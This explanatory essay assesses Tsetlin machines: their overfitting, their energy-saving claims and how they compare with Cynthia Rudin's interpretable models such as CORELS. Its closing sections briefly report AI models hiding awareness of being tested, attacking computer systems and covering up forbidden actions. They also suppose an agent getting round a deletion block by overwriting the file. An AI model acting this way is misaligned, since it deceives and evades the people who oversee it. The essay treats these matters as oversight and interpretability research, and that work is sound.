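In an online discussion started by the user Loud-Consideration-2 in 2023, one commenter argued that logical methods handle raw data badly, even CIFAR-10: "The world is too messy for perfect logical rules". On this view, Tsetlin machines suit small datasets whose useful features have already been extracted.

In the same discussion, Granmo instead said the biggest challenge was "too high expression power that gives overfitting, just like neural networks before us". Overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training examples that don't hold for new ones. A Tsetlin machine with enough long clauses can memorise its training data.

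This seems to conflict with the 2018 paper, which lists as an advantage that "Overfitting is inherently combated". The evidence was that test accuracy on MNIST kept rising even as training accuracy approached 99.9%. But a model can overfit without its test accuracy falling during training, and the same paper's tables show plenty of overfitting. On the digits encoded as bits, the machine scored 100.0% in training and 95.7% on the test. On the board game, its accuracy fell from 96.2% in training to 87.7% on the test, a drop of 8.5 points, compared with 5.0 for the neural network.

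The later CIFAR-10 results partly support both sides. Drop Clause, which randomly switches off clauses to reduce overfitting, reached 75.1% with 60,000 clauses. Granmo's four-machine composite reached the same score with only 2,000 clauses per machine because it gave them better features. The second result fits the commenter's objection fairly well, because people had chosen in advance which features to look for, such as the direction of edges, while a convolutional neural network learns such features from the pixels.

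Neural networks also have a head start of 20 to 30 years of research, as Granmo told Science Norway. That could explain the Tsetlin machine's slow progress on photographs, but it is not evidence that more work would close the gap.

### Why running a Tsetlin machine is cheap

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A clause only has to check whether any literal it includes is false, and a processor can do this for 64 literals at once with bitwise operations such as AND. The machine then counts the clauses' votes. The advantage over neural networks is larger on a custom chip, because an AND gate is far smaller than a multiplier circuit.

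Even if each step takes little computation, a model can need many steps. In Granmo's 2018 MNIST model, each clause had 1,568 possible literals, which fill 25 blocks of 64 bits. Checking every block for all 40,000 clauses takes about a million steps. The plain two-layer network that was slightly more accurate has 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, so it needs about 635,000 multiplications.

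In practice, a program can stop evaluating a clause at the first false literal and skip the literals that the clause excludes. For image tasks, excluded literals make up more than 99% of the total, according to notes from the podcast Edge AI Pod on work at Newcastle University. More waste can be removed because clauses for and against a class often include the same literal, as Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025) point out in *ETHEREAL*.

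Training takes more work, because the feedback rules need random draws to decide which counters move. On a graphics card, Thambawita and colleagues trained 2.4 to 10.9 times as fast as the fastest earlier Tsetlin software for such cards, except on the two smallest tasks. That does not show how the method compares with neural networks, but on viral genomes, GraphTM trained about 2.5 times as fast as a graph neural network. Neither result measures energy use.

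### Where the 10,000-fold claim comes from

In the 2023 discussion, Granmo wrote that Tsetlin machines on small devices can use up to 10,000 times less energy and run up to 1,000 times faster. He linked only to the website of Mignon, a Newcastle University spin-out that now trades as Literal Labs, and gave no measurement.

The larger figure appears to come first from The Next Web's *‘A new way of doing artificial intelligence’* (2023). In it, Mignon's chief executive, Xavier Parkhouse-Parker, spoke of "10,000x performance improvements" over neural-network chips on classification tasks. He did not say whether "performance" meant speed or energy, and the article describes no test that supports the number.

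The claim about energy use has since changed. Literal Labs claims in *Tsetlin Machine & AI sustainability* (2024) that Tsetlin machines use up to 10,000 times less energy than conventional deep learning. TechRadar's *Up to 1000x faster AI startup wants to make GPU training obsolete* makes the comparison with "traditional GPU training", although Granmo had been talking about inference, which means running a trained model.

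Literal Labs' best-documented result is a much smaller gain, with 52 times less energy use and 54 times the speed. According to eeNews Europe's *Literal Labs achieves 50x AI performance using Tsetlin approach*, the company ran its model and rival models on the same ARM microcontroller, on a standard test of spotting odd sounds from machinery. TechRadar's *50x faster 50x thriftier UK AI startup backed by Arm* reports that the model took up only 7.29 kilobytes and the board cost $30.

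Using the same hardware makes this a far better comparison, but the company ran it, it covers only one task, and sources describe the competing system differently. eeNews Europe calls it the state of the art, TechRadar calls it "traditional neural networks", and Tech.eu's *From ARM to Edge AI disruptor* (2025) calls it "equivalent neural networks". The speed and energy figures also largely reflect the same result. A board that finishes 54 times sooner and uses 52 times less energy draws almost the same power as before, so the energy saving comes from the shorter running time.

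The advantage shrinks again when the neural networks have also been simplified. According to the Edge AI Pod notes, the Newcastle machines run 10 times as fast as binarised networks, whose weights take only two values, with energy savings of around 20 times on small devices. Literal Labs cites a Newcastle design that ran up to 13.4 times as fast as networks with low-precision weights. In Electronics Weekly's *A low-power AI alternative to neural networks*, Rishad Shafik of Newcastle says that a Tsetlin machine could recognise 15 spoken keywords with the energy a neural network needs for one. Shafik also says that a Tsetlin machine performs about 65 trillion operations per joule, against fewer than 10 trillion for a neural network. That comparison is less useful because a logical AND does less work than a multiplication.

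Tunheim and colleagues built a convolutional Tsetlin machine accelerator chip. In peer-reviewed measurements, it used 8.6 nanojoules to classify each MNIST digit and processed 60,300 digits a second, which works out to about half a milliwatt. For the 10,000-fold claim to hold on this task, a neural network would have to use 86 microjoules per digit, while a 52-fold saving would require only about 0.45 microjoules. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which neural network and chip are used for comparison.

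The hardware alone can produce a ratio of that size. Thambawita and colleagues ran a Tsetlin machine on a graphics card that draws up to 350 watts, and it classified 10,000 MNIST digits in 0.0163 seconds. That is at most 0.57 millijoules per digit, or about 66,000 times what the chip uses, although the chip also runs a Tsetlin machine. The model on the card was probably much larger, but a comparison of a Tsetlin chip with a neural network on a graphics card would still mostly measure the difference in hardware.

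All of these savings are for running small models, on tasks such as recognising digits, keywords or machine sounds. Even a tenfold saving would be valuable for a battery-powered sensor. But Granmo also aims his climate argument at systems like ChatGPT, which run in data centres and do work that no Tsetlin machine yet does, so their energy use cannot be compared like for like. The more ambitious Tsetlin machines also need data-centre hardware. Grønningsæter's composites and most of the GraphTM experiments ran on NVIDIA's DGX H100 systems. The text classifiers that come closest to BERT get part of their accuracy from GPT-4o or BERT itself, and training those models also used energy.

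## Trust and safety, and the comparison with Cynthia Rudin

A judge or a doctor may have to justify a decision to the person it affects, so they need a model they can explain as well as one that is accurate and uses little energy. The best-known case for readable models in such settings comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable by design instead of adding post-hoc explanations to black boxes. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated to follow or its owner keeps it secret.

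### Why explanations can mislead

A simple model can be used to explain a black box by imitating it. If the two always agreed, the simple model could replace the black box. Wherever they disagree, the explanation is wrong, so a model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation one time in ten, and the person receiving it can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

Even an imitation that gives the right outputs may use different features from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could produce similar scores without using race.

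Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on, but they don't show how the network uses those parts. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other explaining "transverse flute".

The argument works well against models that imitate a black box, but less well against explanations in general. For example, the statement "this score never changes when only the postcode changes" could be entirely true of a black box without reproducing it. Rudin would rather call such findings summaries of predictions than explanations. That seems fair, but an auditor sometimes needs only a summary.

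Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. For a given dataset, take every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R(ε) = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε.

Rudin calls the set of models that do about equally well on the same data the Rashomon set. If the set contains many different models, it probably includes a simple one. That is a reason to look for a simple model, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

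The argument is most convincing when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models and correcting the data helped more than changing the algorithm. The argument is much weaker for photographs, where even the best Tsetlin machines perform much worse than neural networks.

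Rudin suggests a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She goes further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), where she doubts that such decisions ever require a black box.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

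Rudin's main evidence is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from data on Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
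4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. The comparison includes no percentages, so both models' error rates could be high. Even so, their similarity undermines the case for paying for a secret score.

The shorter model is also easier to use correctly. If people mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of 130-item surveys will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with about 3% of three-item surveys. Rudin suspects many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. The CORELS list ignores it too, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

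CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The setting λ is the penalty for each rule in a list, and it is added to the share of cases the list gets wrong to give a score, where lower is better. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules that gets 34% of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules that gets 30% wrong scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the shorter list has the better score. CORELS can prove that no other list has a lower score, and on the Broward County data it did so in under a minute.

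Another of Rudin's models is a points system for estimating the risk of arrest within three years. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24 and another for having at least two prior arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Two other items also concern arrests. The published risks fit the formula 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so a score of 0 means a risk of 26.9% and a score of 2 means 73.1%.

### How Granmo's case differs

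| | Rudin | Granmo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decisions that seriously affect people | A general alternative to deep learning |
| Method | A few rules or points, chosen by a search for the best small model | Many clauses that vote, learned from rewards and penalties |
| Neural networks | Acceptable if their design makes them readable | To be replaced with logic |

The difference in scope affects what counts as evidence. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* lists handwriting recognition and image classification among the low-stakes problems for which people developed machine learning. These are also the main benchmarks for Tsetlin machines. Even one mistake may be unacceptable in a bail hearing, so a good score on MNIST is weak evidence that a model is fit for use there.

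The difference in method matters more to a reader, who can stop at the first matching rule in a CORELS list because that rule decides the answer. In a Tsetlin machine, every matching clause votes. Its standard feedback also has no penalty for extra clauses, whereas CORELS adds a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ were 0.01 and there were two classes, CORELS could never choose more than 50 rules, because their total penalty would exceed 0.50, the highest error rate possible from always predicting the more common class. The Tsetlin model for 569 breast tumours had 1,600 clauses.

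Rudin warns that methods that don't search for the best small model may use 200 conditions where five would be enough. Tsetlin machines may have the same problem. But Rudin accepts that a large logical model can be interpretable if the explanation of each decision is small. This is probably the best defence of the Tsetlin machine, but it fails when hundreds of clauses match one input.

Rudin doesn't share Granmo's objection to arithmetic. Her points system adds numbers, and her colleagues have built neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to those of a known sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities. The network actually computes its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports roughly the same accuracy as the original black boxes. But the network learns its own measure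 of similarity, so a person can see which parts it matched but not necessarily why.

Granmo's group has cited Rudin, though for a fairly limited point. In *Human-Level Interpretable Learning for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2021), Yadav, Jiao and colleagues cite her when they call language models such as BERT "arguably" black boxes. They add that attention weights, which show how much a network draws on each word, do not faithfully explain its answers. Their Tsetlin machine classified opinions about specific features, such as a restaurant's food or service, with 78.02% accuracy on restaurant reviews and 73.51% on laptop reviews.

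Yadav and colleagues also describe an unresolved trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin says it is a myth that such a trade-off must exist. The two positions are compatible, since Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data and Yadav and colleagues are writing about text. But Granmo's group can't assume that Rudin's conclusion holds for the harder tasks it has taken on.

### Can doctors check the rules?

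In the 2018 paper, Granmo says readable patterns make human quality control easier, which can matter in safety-critical fields such as medicine. In his slides *Artificial intelligence* (2018), on the Norwegian government's website, he gives an example of a rule for reading text: if "rash" and "reaction" and "penicillin", then allergy.

A doctor could quickly find a fault in this rule. The note "rash from nettles, no reaction to penicillin" contains all three words, so the rule would vote for an allergy the patient does not have. Finding the same fault in a neural network would probably take many test sentences.

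Repairing the machine is harder than finding the fault. If the doctor deletes the clause, every record it matched loses a vote, including the records of patients who really are allergic. The other clauses learned while this one was voting and may not make up for the lost vote, so someone would have to test the whole machine again.

In the University of Agder's *machine can warn about critical illness and money fraud in seconds*, Granmo says that his group helped the Hospital of Southern Norway with a system that finds information in patient records and suggests diagnoses. It can also predict whether breast cancer will return. The article gives no trial results, so it is unclear whether doctors caught mistakes by reading the rules. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a simple model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors, which is a reason not to assume that the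 doctors did. Granmo also has a business interest in this field, as a co-founder of Tsense Intelligent Healthcare, according to *About the author* on his textbook's website.

### Learning causes

Granmo's talk abstract presents Tsetlin machines as a possible way to overcome deep learning's reliance on correlation. But Granmo lists "causal Tsetlin machine learning" as a topic for future research.

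The Research Council of Norway's *Logic-based Artificial Intelligence Everywhere* describes the results of a project with a 14.6 million kroner grant. It reports no causal result. The closest is a method that uses a Tsetlin machine to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which. The project was mainly about hardware, learning from rewards and learning from unlabelled data, so the lack of a causal result is only weak evidence that none exists.

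A Bayesian network does not necessarily show causes. For two variables A and B,

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B).

An arrow from A to B therefore fits the data exactly as well as an arrow from B to A. If A is pneumonia and B is a cough, a doctor knows the arrow should go from A to B, but the data on these two variables can't establish the direction without an experiment or further assumptions.

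An ordinary Tsetlin machine can learn a misleading correlation just as a neural network can. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's illness. Suppose portable machines took 60% of the X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of the rest, and that "portable" is one of a Tsetlin machine's features. A clause containing only "portable" matches 60% of the pneumonia examples. This is above the 25.6% threshold at s = 3.9, so Type I feedback strengthens the clause. Type II feedback may add other literals, but it never removes "portable".

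A radiologist could at least notice the word in the printed clause, but if the features were pixels, the clue would be only a few marks in the corner of a grid. The researchers in Rudin's example did find the problem, even though they used a neural network.

### Do readable rules prevent bias?

Granmo told Science Norway that neural networks often amplify whatever is most common in their data. He said AI is now very good at understanding health data from white men but "overlooks other groups", and he called this a democratic issue.

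The Tsetlin machine also favours common patterns. In the 2018 paper, Granmo says it allocates clauses according to how often patterns occur, and he assumes that every pattern worth learning occurs with a probability above 1/s. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and a minority of 100 have different symptoms from the rest. A clause that fits only the minority matches 10% of the class, but at s = 3.9 it needs to match more than 1/3.9, or 25.6%, so it tends to lose its literals.

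The voting margin T can preserve the minority clause. Once the vote sum for the 900 majority patients reaches 0.9T, each of them triggers feedback with probability 0.05, while each minority patient with a vote sum of zero triggers it with probability 0.5. On average, 45 majority patients and 50 minority patients then trigger feedback in one pass through the data. The minority clause matches 50 of these 95 patients, or 53%, and can persist. But if the majority's vote sum stops at 0.5T, the clause matches only 50 of 275, or 18%, which is too low. The outcome depends on the settings and the data, so Granmo's claim that the problem comes from how neural networks work is too simple.

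No setting helps if the data leave out a group or the labels are unfair. The CORELS list does not include race, but it uses prior offences, which are correlated with race. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the list will wrongly rate members of that group as more dangerous.

Reading the list shows which condition to question, but measuring the harm it does requires comparing error rates between groups. That comparison needs only the model's outputs and the true outcomes, so people can do it with a black box too. Rudin makes the more careful claim that interpretable models can make bias much easier to "detect and debate", but they don't prevent it.

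### Reading neural networks instead

Robert Jenssen replies to Granmo that researchers can calculate what a neural network prioritises and can use experts' knowledge to improve networks. Jenssen has a professional stake in this approach because, according to UiT's *Robert Jenssen*, he directs a centre for deep-learning research on images.

Rudin's criticism of heat maps applies to the first half of the reply, because knowing what a network prioritises doesn't show how it uses that information. The second half is closer to Rudin's view. She counts a model as at least partly interpretable if knowledge of the field constrains its form. That could include Jenssen's mammogram model, though the whole network would still not be readable.

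Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one of the main teams trying to understand how neural networks work. For years the team aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

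Translating a network's internal activity into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

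During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to back up these findings with other methods because the training does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a code that recovers the numbers well but misleads a human reader.

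Rudin identified this weakness in post-hoc explanations, but here people use the explanation as a lead to investigate, which is less risky than relying on it to justify a decision. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

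If Cammarata is right, Granmo's description of a neural network as a lump that is "difficult to split up" is out of date. But someone who understood each neuron would still have to work out what thousands of them do together, as readers of Tsetlin machines must with clauses.

### Large companies and superintelligence

Granmo's objection that a few large companies own deep learning has some merit, because free code and cheap hardware could make hospitals or small firms less dependent on them for narrow tasks. But readable rules don't help the public if their owner keeps them secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, and by her definition a Tsetlin machine with secret clauses is also a black box.

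Little is on record about Granmo's views on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or on how governments should regulate AI. *About the author* says that he was "fascinated by the idea of superintelligence" when young. One of his 2018 slides is titled "Machine morality: computing right and wrong", but he takes no position on policy in the slides. His Agder colleague Morten Goodwin has been more outspoken. Rognsvåg (2026), in *Ut mot Trumps KI-omdøping*, reports that Goodwin objects to the US government's decision to rename AI "superintelligence" and says that superintelligence does not exist yet. It is not known whether Granmo agrees.

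### What readable classifiers could do for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself. A readable classifier could control some of its actions. Suppose an agent asks to delete a file, and a Tsetlin machine has learned the rule "IF the file is outside the project folder AND NOT approved by a person THEN block". The rule uses two true-or-false features, so an auditor can check all four cases. If the operating system supplies the features, the agent can't change the result by wording its request differently.

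The rule covers only what its features describe, so an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file might overwrite it with blank text instead. A broader rule might need a feature such as "this request is deceptive", and if a neural network has to judge that, the readable rule depends on a black box. Training a Tsetlin machine on the agent's internal activity would not solve this, because Booleanisation would produce literals such as "number 512 is above 0.3", which a person could read but not interpret.

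Reading the classifier also wouldn't explain why the agent tried to delete the file. Lindsey mentions AI systems that have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know why the model acted, and its written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Since no Tsetlin machine can do the work of these models, tools for reading neural networks are needed whether or not Granmo is right about classifiers.

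Rudin's proposed rule would not restrict general-purpose models themselves, because no interpretable model performs as well across the same range of tasks, but it could restrict particular uses of them. For example, a court could use a chatbot to predict who will be arrested again only if the chatbot were more accurate than an interpretable model made up of three rules.
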